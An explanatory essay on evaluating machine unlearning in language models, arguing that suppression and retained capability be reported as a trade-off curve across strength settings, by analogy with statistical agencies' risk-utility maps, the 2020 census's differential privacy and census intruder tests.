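# Reporting the Trade-off Between Suppression and Retained Capability in Unlearning Evaluations

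## What unlearning and concept erasure do, and why one pair of scores is not enough

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that a chosen part of what it learned no longer affects it, while its other abilities stay intact. Large language models memorise fragments of their training text, including personal details and copyrighted passages, and they learn things that could help someone plan a biological or computer attack. European Union privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors sue over the use of their books, and some developers want to remove hazardous knowledge before release. Retraining the model without the offending material would meet most of these demands, but it costs too much for a large model.

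Unlearning is older than language models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy regulation and to early schemes such as SISA training, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. A deletion request then means retraining only the sub-models trained on the deleted data. Because such a scheme has to be in place before training starts, most methods for language models instead adjust the finished model's weights with a short further round of training. Lizzo and Heck distinguish unlearning from pruning, which removes parameters to shrink a model without targeting particular knowledge, and from ordinary fine-tuning, which may hide a behaviour but often damages unrelated abilities.

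The *original model* is the model before any changes. The *forget set* is the data or questions that represent the knowledge to be removed, and the *retain set* represents what the model should keep. A *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch without the forget set; it shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on that material. A *strength setting* is any adjustable quantity that trades retained capability for suppression, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the weight on one term of the objective.

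### Methods and benchmarks

The crudest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its prediction error on the forget set. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the average prediction error, and one or both terms usually have an adjustable weight. Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the probability that the original model gave them. Its updates weaken as that probability falls, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's activations at a chosen layer. It moves the activations for forget-set text towards one fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values.

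Three benchmarks supply most of the scores in this literature. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on facts about 200 fictitious authors, then tests methods for making it forget 1, 5 or 10% of them. Suppression is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference on the probability each assigns to wrong answers relative to right ones. Retained capability is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the other fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures suppression by verbatim continuation, question answering and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data, and retained capability by question answering about material that should stay. WMDP, as summarised in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues,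 2025), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Suppression is a fall in accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, and retained capability is usually measured with MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects.

TOFU and MUSE can include a retrained reference because they add the material in a brief fine-tuning stage, and retraining repeats only that stage. WMDP has no such reference because the knowledge it tests comes from the model's general training.

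Concept erasure has an aim related to that of unlearning, but it targets an attribute or a concept, whereas unlearning usually starts from a body of text. An engineer might alter a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it turns its input, so that a classifier can no longer predict a person's gender from them. Another might alter an image generator so that a prompt naming a living painter no longer produces pictures in that painter's style. Lee and colleagues count text-to-image generation among the applications of unlearning, and the evaluator has the same two questions to answer: whether the concept still appears and what else the model lost. A retrained reference is harder to obtain for concept erasure, because nobody can identify all the training examples that taught a model about gender.

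### Removing knowledge and no longer showing it

A model that fails to answer a question may have lost the answer or may only have stopped giving it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have blurred this difference by using the word "unlearning" for aims with different guarantees. They would reserve the word for a procedure that, given training data D and a precisely specified forget set F, produces a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without F. This definition does not require the model to fail questions about F. In the exact version, the procedure yields the same distribution over models as retraining does. In the approximate version, the distance between the two distributions, on a stated measure, stays below a stated tolerance.

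By this standard, much of the work in the field is not unlearning. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of certain outputs, and RMU's manipulation of internal activations as obfuscation. They also distinguish unlearning from editing, which overwrites one fact with another, and from training a model to refuse. They interpret WMDP as measuring the suppression of a capability, since it does not start from a defined subset of the training data.

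In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission, the model gets better at mathematics, and the developer must later unlearn the traces. If the test consists of the problems in those traces, a model can pass by refusing to answer them. It may still have the general skill it gained from the traces, which a model retrained without them might lack.

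In a section titled "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?", Yoon and colleagues grant that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the goal is to control outputs. In many deployments, the harm comes from a user extracting a home address, a chapter of a novel or a dangerous protocol. But they argue that non-disclosure is not enough when the application requires the influence of the data to be gone, or when the result must survive later changes to the model. Material that seemed forgotten has come back in response to paraphrased and multilingual questions, after small amounts of further fine-tuning, and even after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

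The reply is persuasive for a company that publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune them, but less so for a company that keeps the weights and controls every query. Removing training data also doesn't guarantee that a model stops showing the knowledge. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a model retrained without a document may still answer questions about it, because the same facts appear elsewhere in the training data. That result satisfies a request to delete the document but not a request to keep a weapons protocol from users. Since meeting one aim doesn't guarantee meeting the other, an evaluator has to know why somebody wanted the knowledge gone. We can still use the word "unlearning" loosely, as most of the literature does. From here on, *suppression* means how far the targeted knowledge has stopped showing under a stated test, regardless of what remains in the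 weights.

### The untouched model and the ruined model

Neither a suppression score nor a retention score is useful on its own, because wrecking the model maximises the first and doing nothing maximises the second. MUSE's news task shows both cases. It scores answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. The original model gets 63.9 on questions about the forget set and 55.2 on questions about the retain set. After plain gradient ascent, it gets 0.0 on both.

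The retrained reference scores 33.1 on the forget questions and 55.0 on the retain questions. It never saw the articles, but the word-overlap metric gives credit for plausible guesses, so the target for the forget questions should not be zero. The model that scores 0.0 can no longer answer anything, including what a model that never saw the articles could guess.

This kind of damage is common. Maini and colleagues found unlearned models producing gibberish on all four of their question sets after two passes through the forget set, even with methods that also trained on retain data. One model's answer about an author's literary future ended by repeating the word "running" over and over. They concluded that evaluation needs two axes, and reporting a pair of scores is now normal practice. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, tabulates TOFU's forget quality and model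 utility.

A pair of scores reveals both extremes, but most results lie somewhere between them, and where a result lies depends on the strength setting as well as the method. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) proposes a method whose objective adds a forgetting term, multiplied by a weight λ, to a term that penalises any change on the retain set. At λ = 0 the model stays exactly as it was, and raising λ gives forgetting more weight relative to the retain set. Other methods have equivalent controls. With zero training steps they all return the original model, and a high enough learning rate will ruin almost any network. As Shkabrii and colleagues note, a single reported checkpoint shows one point of a method's trade-off. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that many untuned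 configurations lost the retain set about as fast as the forget set, and that changing one shared learning rate could reverse which of two methods scored better.

Authors know this, and they usually try several settings before they report one. The rule by which they pick it then becomes part of the result:

- *ShadowBench* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the deepest suppression among those that stop naming the target without collapsing.
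- *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) looks for the sharpest fall on the forget questions at minimal cost in MMLU. For RMU on one model, the search ran over steering coefficients (the length of the random target vector) from 5 to 1,000, and it settled on 100 for cybersecurity and 30 for biology.
- *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) sets a floor of 40% on a retention score and then prefers checkpoints that still answer fewer than 4% of the forget questions, even over checkpoints with slightly better retention.

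Each rule is defensible, but they could pick three different checkpoints from the same set of runs. A reader who sees only the selected checkpoint's pair of scores cannot tell how much of the result is due to the method rather than the selection rule.

### The axes

The first step in the remedy is a plot with suppression on the horizontal axis and retained capability on the vertical axis, where higher values are better on both. The original model sits at the top left, a ruined model at the bottom right, and the ideal result at the top right. This layout, used from here on, is only a convention. Maini and colleagues put forget quality on the vertical axis, so readers need to swap the axes before comparing those plots with the ones here. Statistical agencies use a similar plot, the R-U map, with disclosure risk in place of suppression.

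Many raw scores point the wrong way for such a plot, since a low score on forget questions is the desired outcome. Shkabrii and colleagues solve this by rescaling. Suppression becomes 0 at the original model's score and 1 at the retrained reference's score, retained capability becomes a fraction of the original model's, and both stop at 1. Here is the same arithmetic applied to five models from the news task of Lee and colleagues:

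| Model | Forget questions | Retain questions | Suppression | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original on the retain set | 50.2 | 44.8 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Gradient difference | 31.0 | 27.3 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 55.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

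Because the suppression score is capped at 1, gradient difference gets the same score as gradient ascent alone, even though gradient difference performs close to the retrained reference on the forget questions and gradient ascent far overshoots it.

The two rows with intermediate results are harder to compare. The penalised version of gradient ascent keeps more capability, but gradient difference suppresses more. Lee and colleagues ran both at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and stopped each at the first pass through the data where its retain score fell below the retrained reference's, or after ten passes if it never did. That rule gives little control over where a run ends up. The original model starts only 0.2 points above the threshold, and gradient ascent alone fell from above the threshold to zero between two consecutive checks. If gradient difference had been run more gently, the model might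 have kept 90% of its capability at a suppression of 0.44, which would make gradient difference the better method at that level, or 60%, which would make it the worse one. The table includes only one setting of each method, so readers can't tell from it which is better.

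## How statistical agencies plot disclosure risk against data utility

Statistical agencies had to decide how strongly to apply a protection method long before researchers began working on unlearning in language models. A census bureau promises its respondents confidentiality but must also publish useful data from their answers. The more it alters the answers, the safer the respondents are and the less researchers can learn. In *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001) proposed plotting this trade-off across the range of settings an agency might use. They called the plot the R-U confidentiality map, where R stands for disclosure risk and U for data utility.

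### Why agencies alter data after removing the names

Deleting names, addresses and social security numbers is the obvious first step, but the remaining data may still identify someone. Suppose a survey file includes a 61-year-old dentist with four children in a small county. Someone with a named marketing database or voter list can look for people who fit that description. If only one does, they can attach a name to the dentist's income and every other answer in the record. Statisticians call this matching *record linkage*. Duncan and colleagues pointed out that databases with names had become cheap, linkage software was easy to get, and linkage attempts often succeeded.

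A *data snooper* is someone who has legitimate access to the published data and uses it against the agency's purposes. The term doesn't cover people who break into the agency's computers or researchers who merely explore the data for patterns. The agency can't lock the snooper out, because it publishes the data for everyone.

Agencies therefore change the data as well. They report incomes in bands of $5,000, replace every value above a ceiling with the ceiling (top-coding), swap records between neighbouring areas, publish only a sample, or add random noise. None of these methods makes a release completely safe. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), the US federal statistical system has acknowledged since 1978 that any public release from a confidential source carries some risk. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) describes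 these methods as limiting how finely anyone can draw inferences from the data, while always leaving some personal information in it.

Each method also makes the data less useful. A researcher who needs individual records cannot use a table of income bands, and coarsening a field like gender removes it. Agencies used to balance risk against utility by judgment. *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality* (Cox, 2011) describes the usual routine, in which staff apply some protection until they are comfortable with the risk, compare a few key estimates from the original and altered files, and adjust by hand if the estimates disagree. Cox objects that this procedure is hard to reproduce or to use for comparing two treatments. The same objection largely applies when an unlearning paper reports only one of several tuned settings.

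### The map for added noise

In the simplest case, each respondent has one number, such as income. The agency holds values x₁ to xₙ for n people, drawn from a population with mean μ and variance σ². It adds independent random noise with mean zero and variance λ² to each value, then publishes the noisy values. The strength setting is λ², where zero leaves the file unchanged and larger values add more noise.

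An honest researcher wants to know the population mean and estimates it by averaging the published values. Sampling contributes σ²/n to the variance of that average, and the noise contributes λ²/n. Duncan and colleagues define utility as the reciprocal of the researcher's mean squared error, so

U = n/(σ² + λ²).

A snooper wants one person's value, which they call τ. Risk is the reciprocal of the snooper's mean squared error in guessing τ, so an accurate guess means a high risk. If the snooper can link the target to a particular published record, the natural guess is the value in that record. It differs from the truth only by the noise, and so

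R = 1/λ².

Without noise this risk is infinite, because the snooper reads the exact value.

A snooper who can't link has to guess in some other way, for instance by taking the average of the whole published file. Two things make this guess wrong. The average is itself uncertain, with variance (σ² + λ²)/n, and the target differs from the population mean by some amount whose square is (μ − τ)². For a typical target, Duncan and colleagues set that square to its average over the population, which is σ². Adding the two terms and taking the reciprocal gives

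R = n/((n + 1)σ² + λ²).

Suppose n = 200, σ² = 1, and the agency tolerates a risk of at most 5, which means the snooper's typical error is at least 0.45 standard deviations. If the snooper can link, the agency needs 1/λ² = 5, so λ² = 0.20 and utility is 200/1.2 = 166.7. (Duncan and colleagues print 0.21 and 165.) The unaltered file has a utility of 200, so the noise reduces utility by about 17%. If the snooper can't link, the risk is 200/201, or just under 1, before the agency adds any noise, so it could publish the file unaltered.

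Disclosure risk comes entirely from the possibility of linkage, so making linkage harder is very useful. Duncan and colleagues give sampling as an example. If the file covers only some of the population, a perfect match with a named record doesn't prove that the snooper has found the right person.

### Curves for different attackers cross

It would be convenient if one attacker were always the most dangerous, because the agency could then plot a single curve. Duncan and colleagues show that this fails even in their simple model. They add a snooper who can't link but knows that the target sits at the 99th percentile, perhaps because the target is known locally as one of the richest people around. This snooper guesses the 99th percentile of the published values. With normally distributed data and noise, the risk is approximately

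R = 1/[(σ² + λ²)·p(1 − p)/(n·φ(z)²) + z²·(√(σ² + λ²) − σ)²],

where p is 0.99, z is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution (about 2.33) and φ is its density. The first term in the brackets is the sampling error of the percentile. The second is a bias: noise spreads the published values out, so their 99th percentile lies above the true one. Evaluating the three risk formulas for n = 200 and σ² = 1 gives these results:

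| λ² | Utility | Risk: snooper links the record | Risk: snooper knows the 99th percentile | Risk: snooper knows neither, typical target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 181.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 166.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 133.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 50.0 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

At λ² = 0.2, which just met the tolerance against linkage, the snooper who knows the percentile still has a risk score of 7.5. Reducing that score to 5 requires a λ² of about 0.30, which lowers utility to about 153. At λ² = 3, the snoopers' ranking reverses. The published values are spread twice as widely as the true ones, so the percentile guess is far too high, and a snooper who guesses the average does better than either of the others.

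A competent snooper would drop a tactic that had stopped working. Someone who can link should switch to the average once λ² exceeds (n + 1)σ²/(n − 1), which is 1.01 here. The low figures at the bottom of the table therefore apply only to particular tactics, and a snooper with the same knowledge could do better. Duncan and colleagues recommend protecting against the worst snooper the agency has reason to expect, which means using the highest curve on the map at each setting. Unlearning scores call for the same caution, because a single attack that fails at a high strength setting may only have been the wrong attack for that setting.

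The percentile snooper is also assumed not to know λ². If the agency publishes it, the snooper can correct the bias and recover much of the lost accuracy. Honest researchers might also want λ² to correct their own estimates.

### Two maps from real data

Duncan and colleagues drew their first map from an experiment by Jay Kim and William Winkler on the 1993 Annual Housing Survey. Kim's method adds noise that multiplies every variance and covariance by 1 + λ². From 64,998 records, they picked 771 with unusual combinations of characteristics and used linkage software to try to match them with their altered versions. The software had the original values, which is about as much information as any snooper could have. Risk is the share of the 771 records matched correctly, and utility is 1/(1 + λ²), the precision of an estimated mean relative to its precision in the unaltered file.

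With almost no noise, the software found about 16% of the targets. At λ² = 0.23, the share had dropped to about 11% and utility had dropped to 0.81. At λ² = 9, the last setting, the share was still about 11%, but utility had dropped to 0.10. Duncan and colleagues concluded that there was little value in raising λ² beyond about 0.2.

The risk stopped falling because many of the records still matched had blank or capped values in most of their financial fields. The noise didn't alter those values, or the region, number of bedrooms or year of construction, so adding more of it would never have hidden those households. Someone who saw only the last point would have thought that protecting 89% of the targets meant losing 90% of the utility, when nearly the same protection was possible with a 19% loss.

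The second data set came from the Teacher Followup Survey of 1994–95 and covered the household incomes of part-time teachers in private schools. The incomes ranged from $2,000 to $95,200, with a mean of $20,100 and a standard deviation of $13,300. Because an income can't be negative, the agency in this example replaces any negative result with zero after adding the noise, which makes the formulas above inaccurate. Duncan and colleagues therefore used simulation. For each of several noise levels between 5% and 100% of the sample variance, they generated 200 altered files, carried out the snooper's guess and the researcher's estimate on each, and averaged the squared errors.

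They set the tolerance so that a snooper must be off by at least $5,000 on average, a risk of 1/5,000², or 4 × 10⁻⁸. When the snooper knows that the target has the highest income in the sample and guesses the highest published value, adding noise equal to 12% of the sample variance meets this tolerance. Researchers then keep 89% of the utility of the unaltered file.

When the snooper knows that the target has the lowest income, no amount of noise brings the risk within the tolerance. The lowest true income is $2,000 and no published value can be below zero, so guessing the lowest published value can't undershoot by more than $2,000. That puts the risk at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, six times the tolerance. This result depends partly on the choice of measure, because a guess of zero for someone who earned $2,000 is 100% off in relative terms. But the guess still reveals that the person is poor, which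 may be exactly what they wanted to keep private.

The simulation also found that, for every target tested, a snooper who knew the record's rank posed a greater disclosure risk than one who could link the record. A final map compared noise with the same variance for everybody to noise with double the variance for incomes above $35,000. Against a snooper who knew that the target was at the 99th percentile, the uneven noise kept more utility at the same risk. Duncan and colleagues warn against choosing a method from one such map, since an agency has to expect several kinds of snooper.

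### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau faced the same choice for the whole country. For the censuses of 1990 to 2010, it protected its tables mainly by swapping some households between areas. Its own researchers later rebuilt individual records from the published 2010 tables and estimated that an attacker using commercial databases could correctly identify between 52 million and 179 million people. The Bureau came to believe that swapping was too weak. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (National Academies, 2023) points out that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have identified anyone from the swapped files.

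For 2020 the Bureau switched to a method that rests on *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can change what the agency publishes. Let x be the full database and x′ the same database without one record, and let M be the procedure that adds the noise. M is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs E,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

The number ε is the *privacy-loss budget*, and the small number δ allows rare exceptions. When both are zero, the output is equally likely with or without the record, so it protects everybody completely and contains no information. A larger ε means less noise. If the agency answers several questions from the same data, the total is the sum of the separate budgets, and each table it publishes uses up some of that total.

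To let people judge the effect, the Bureau ran the new system on the 2010 census and released the results, which users could compare with the 2010 tables they already had. The main releases up to the final settings for the redistricting file, according to the National Academies and the Bureau, were these:

| Release | ε, persons | ε, housing | What changed or what users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4 | 2 | Users found large errors for small areas and small population groups |
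| May 2020 | 4 | 2 | Better processing of the numbers after adding noise |
| September 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | Tribal areas handled in their own geographic hierarchy |
| April 2021 | 4 and 10.3 | 0.5 and 1.9 | New type of noise with fewer extreme errors; explicit accuracy target |
| June 2021 (final) | 17.14 | 2.47 | Extra budget mainly for total population, race and ethnicity |

The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) differs on one detail, giving 0.5 as the housing budget for all four releases before April 2021.

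The Census Bureau tested many more points on the trade-off curve than it released publicly. According to its *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), a committee of senior officials looked at the trade-off between accuracy and privacy loss at several values of ε before settling on the first release. The April 2021 release followed more than 600 experimental runs. Its accuracy target required that, in areas with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group be within five percentage points of the counted share 95% of the time.

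Accuracy improved over this period because the software got better and the budget grew, and the releases make it possible to separate the two effects. From October 2019 to September 2020 the budget for persons stayed at 4, so any improvement in the person tables came from better software. In April 2021 the Bureau published one set of files at the old budget and another at the new one, and asked for comments within a month (Census Bureau, 2021). Users could compare the two sets to see how much the larger budget improved accuracy with the software held fixed. If the Bureau had released only the new setting, nobody outside could have said how much of the gain came from the improved method and how much from weaker protection. Similarly, if an unlearning paper changes its objective and its learning rate together, readers can't tell how much each change contributed to the result.

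The final budget for the redistricting data totalled 19.61, and most of the increase went to population counts and race-by-ethnicity tables for block groups (clusters of census blocks) and larger areas, according to Census Bureau (2021). The data's usefulness still varied with the size of the place, which a national average would not show. Among incorporated places with 500 or fewer people, about 5% had population errors of 5% or more. In Tennessee, which distributes tax revenue by population, the National Academies estimated that an error like this could cost or bring a small town $2,000 to $3,000. Planners in northern Virginia judged household-size data unfit for use in traffic zones with fewer than 450 people but reliable in those with 1,000 or more. In a later file with more tables, New York City's analysts found the age data good enough for neighbourhoods of about 40,000 people.

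Some of the error came from adjustments the Bureau made after adding the noise. A noisy count can fall below zero, but the Bureau had decided to publish no negative counts and to keep state totals exact. Raising the negative counts meant lowering others, so small groups tended to come out too large and some large ones too small.

In June 2021, News Center Maine quoted the Bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, as saying that the settings struck the best balance between usable statistics and privacy. Critics faulted the result on both counts. The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had earlier complained that the data were inaccurate, now said that ε was so high that the method would offer little protection. Both complaints can be valid, because a trade-off curve may have no point that is acceptable on both axes.

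Ruggles's complaint is hard to settle, because ε sets a mathematical guarantee and doesn't measure what an attacker can find out. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 4 caps the ratio of the two probabilities at about 55, whereas 19.61 caps it at over 300 million. A cap that high guarantees very little, but an actual attack might still fail. The National Academies panel wrote that the protection achieved at such values is hard to know. The Bureau had measured utility in great detail but had much less evidence about risk. The panel supported the aim of stronger protection but found that the new system had delayed the data, reduced their content and impaired the quality of some of them. The main demographic file, for instance, had 36 census-block tables, compared with 73 in 2010.

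In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's statistical products. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression as a last resort. Desfontaines, who works on privacy, argues that taking away a tool doesn't remove the trade-off. Census officials have since conceded that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The loss of utility will now take the form of missing tables instead of noisy ones.

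### A guide to thinking or to acting

Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011) argue in *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* that this framework is a powerful guide to thinking about the problem but doesn't give an agency a sound basis for acting. They make their case mainly for transparency, tabular data and survey weights, and more briefly for longitudinal studies and surveys that draw on administrative records.

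In the noise example, transparency is a problem because publishing λ² helps both the researcher and the snooper. How much the agency discloses about its method is therefore a separate decision, and a map that varies only λ² omits it. Survey weights raise a different problem. A weight is the number of people in the population that a respondent represents, so a utility score that ignores the weights may look acceptable even when estimates of national totals are wrong.

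Cox's 2011 paper gives an example for tables. Many agencies treat a cell as risky if it counts fewer than some threshold of people, say five. Suppose 90 of a group's 100 members share a sensitive trait. The rule does not flag this cell, yet anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can attribute the trait to them with 90% confidence. If only two of the 100 have the trait, the rule flags the cell, although the same inference would be right just 2% of the time. The rule is still useful against someone looking for any identifiable person, since such a search would start with small cells. But an agency that used it to measure risk on the map could release the wrong table.

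One reply is that people have used the framework to make decisions. In *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem*, Gomatam, Karr and Sanil (2004) use measures of risk and utility to choose one release from a possibly large set of candidates, which differ in how many records are swapped and on which attributes. Karr is also an author of the later critique. Cox, too, reports a success in a narrow case, where an analysis of rounding found one rule that was best for data quality and also left an attacker with no reason to favour any possible original count over another.

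These successes depend on someone having already defined risk and utility. In *Database Security and Confidentiality*, Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2004), who devised the map, say that both measures should be tailored to the situation, and show that noise that biases one regression estimate can leave another unchanged. Even with good measures, someone still has to choose the tolerance. The Census Bureau could not have determined from any plot how many dollars of misdirected tax revenue a given amount of privacy was worth.

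A map can rule out settings that are *dominated*, meaning that another setting does at least as well on both measures and better on one. It also shows how much utility is lost with each further step in protection, as it did for the housing data. Cox and colleagues are right that this doesn't determine which setting to choose, but that matters most to an organisation that has to release something. A researcher who publishes an unlearning method usually releases only the results to the public, and can leave the choice of setting to whoever deploys the method, provided that the paper shows the choices.

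### What carries over to unlearning

Most parts of the R-U map have a counterpart in the evaluation of unlearning:

| Statistical release | Unlearning |
|---|---|
| Original survey file | Original model |
| Altered file that the agency publishes | Unlearned model |
| One respondent's value | A fact or passage that the forget set stands for |
| Data snooper | Attacker who tries to get the knowledge back out |
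| Ability to link a record, or knowledge of its rank | Access to the weights or only to answers; partial knowledge of the material |
| Researcher who estimates a mean | Ordinary user, represented by the retain set and general tests |
| Noise variance λ² or budget ε | Strength setting |
| Disclosure risk R | The reverse of suppression |
| Data utility U | Retained capability |
| Tolerated risk | Lowest suppression that the developer will accept |
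| Even and uneven noise on one map | Two unlearning methods on one plot |

Duncan and colleagues plot utility on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis, so the ideal result is at the bottom right. Swapping the axes and reversing the risk scale gives the layout with suppression on the horizontal axis and the ideal result at the top right.

The analogy is weakest where it treats knowledge as a record. A survey file keeps each income in one cell, and the agency knows how much noise it added to that cell, so it can calculate the risk from λ². A language model has no such cell for the plot of a novel. Nobody can calculate from a learning rate how well an attacker will do, so the evaluator has to run the method at each setting and attack the result, as Duncan and colleagues did with the teachers' incomes. An agency can also go through every row of its file, whereas a forget set only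 samples the ways someone might ask for the knowledge.

A model may also infer a removed fact from facts it kept. Agencies face a simple version of this problem when a table shows a row total and every cell but one. Subtraction recovers the missing number, so they blank out additional cells. They can do this because they know all the sums in the table. Nobody has a list of the inferences that could lead a model from general chemistry back to a dangerous synthesis. Closing off those routes means removing adjacent knowledge that the model should keep. An unlearning curve can therefore flatten as the housing curve did, with stronger settings destroying capability while the attacker's remaining route stays open.

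The retrained reference has no real equivalent on the R-U map, where less risk is always better. Differential privacy comes closest, because its definition compares the output with and without one person's record, but the comparison is a mathematical bound, and the agency doesn't publish a second release to measure against. The noise example does include something like a baseline. A snooper who can't link records has a risk score of about 1 at every noise setting in the table above, because the population average gives some information about everyone, including people who never answered the survey. Similarly, the retrained model on MUSE's news task scored 33.1 on questions about articles it had never seen.

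An evaluator who has a retrained reference should mark it on the plot, although none of these sources prescribes this. The mark distinguishes between what the model learned from the forget set and what it could have guessed anyway. If the aim is to undo the effect of certain training data, suppression past the mark has no benefit and probably reduces capability. If the aim is to keep a weapons protocol from users, suppression to the mark may not be enough, and the developer has to set a tolerance as an agency would. No retrained reference exists for hazardous knowledge of the kind that WMDP tests, so the developer can only state a tolerance.

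## Stating who the attacker is before measuring

A tolerance makes sense only for a particular attacker. In the noise example, the same setting met the agency's limit against one snooper and failed against another. An unlearned model can likewise withstand one attacker and fail against another. The evaluator should describe the attacker before running any tests, because an evaluator who waits until afterwards can usually find an attack that the method withstands.

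### How agencies describe an intruder

Statisticians call a person who attacks published data an *intruder*. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical disclosure control* (1999) defines a disclosure scenario as a model of what a hypothetical intruder knows and does. In the same issue, Mark Elliot and Angela Dale complain that agencies often analyse the data when they should start with the intruder.

Earlier researchers had split the risk into two factors:

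P(identification) = P(identification | attempt) × P(attempt).

In 1991, Marsh and colleagues used this formula to argue for releasing samples of individual records from the British census. They calculated that an attempt to identify someone had a negligible chance of success, and reasoned that this would discourage people from trying. Elliot and Dale objected that the chance of success depends on the method of attack, which in turn depends on what the intruder wants. Marsh and colleagues had imagined a company using census records to enlarge its own database, but a journalist who wants to discredit the census needs only one match, and can choose anyone with unusual characteristics. People who attack unlearned models also have different motives. Someone who wants to embarrass a developer needs to recover only one passage, while someone who wants to follow a dangerous protocol needs every step.

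Elliot and Dale's scheme for describing an attack has 11 headings. *Means* covers the intruder's skills, knowledge and computing power, and *opportunity* covers access to the data, whether through a licence, a colluding colleague, hacking or theft. For widely used files, Elliot and Dale think it prudent to assume a determined intruder will get access. Another heading covers whether the intruder could reach the same goal more easily another way.

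Their category of knowledge includes *response knowledge*, which means knowing that a particular person is in the file. This helps an intruder a great deal. UKAN's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020) gives the example of a staff satisfaction survey, where the managers who read the results know that most or all of their staff took part and may recognise somebody without trying.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations to imagine a *motivated intruder*. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and will question people who might know more. Possible intruders include investigative journalists, stalkers, estranged partners, industrial spies and researchers trying to show that the anonymisation is weak. For high-value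 data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law. The ICO adopted the guidance in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*, and put it under review that June after a change in the law.

### An intruder test on the 2011 census

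Agencies sometimes recruit people to play the intruder. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran before it published its tables. One reason for the test was a court case over the Department of Health's refusal to release detailed abortion statistics. The High Court found the department's rules too cautious in some circumstances, partly because the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the women.

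ONS had protected the census by swapping a small share of households between areas. It could publish tables with counts of one because nobody outside ONS could be sure that the person counted lived in that area. The test measured how often intruders were right when they claimed to have identified someone.

Eighteen people took part, all ONS staff except one contractor, because the unpublished data required security clearance. Each had 89 tables for an area of their choice, about three and a half hours, a second laptop with unrestricted internet access and up to £50 for paid search websites. They could try to identify themselves, people they knew or strangers. For each claim, they wrote down a name, an address and how confident they were, and ONS checked the claim against the scanned census form.

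They made more than 50 claims, and about 45% were correct. Claims about themselves or their family were correct 61% of the time, compared with 36% for neighbours. All but one of the claims were about people the intruder knew personally. Only one intruder claimed to have linked public information from the internet to someone in the tables, and that claim was wrong. The result therefore depended largely on prior knowledge, and Tudor and colleagues concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify anyone without it.

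Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Claims made with 60–79% confidence were correct 67% of the time, but those made with 80–100% confidence were correct only 47% of the time. Some intruders had forgotten what they wrote on their own census form. ONS's minimum standard was that most claims should be wrong. The claims met this standard overall but not in the 60–79% band. ONS withheld the number of claims in each band for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell whether the result for the 60–79% band is more than chance.

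Intruders also didn't always learn anything from a correct claim. An intruder who uses their sister's age and occupation to find her in a table may learn nothing new. Tudor and colleagues report that intruders inferred something new in very few cases, and not always correctly, though some may have stopped looking once they found the person.

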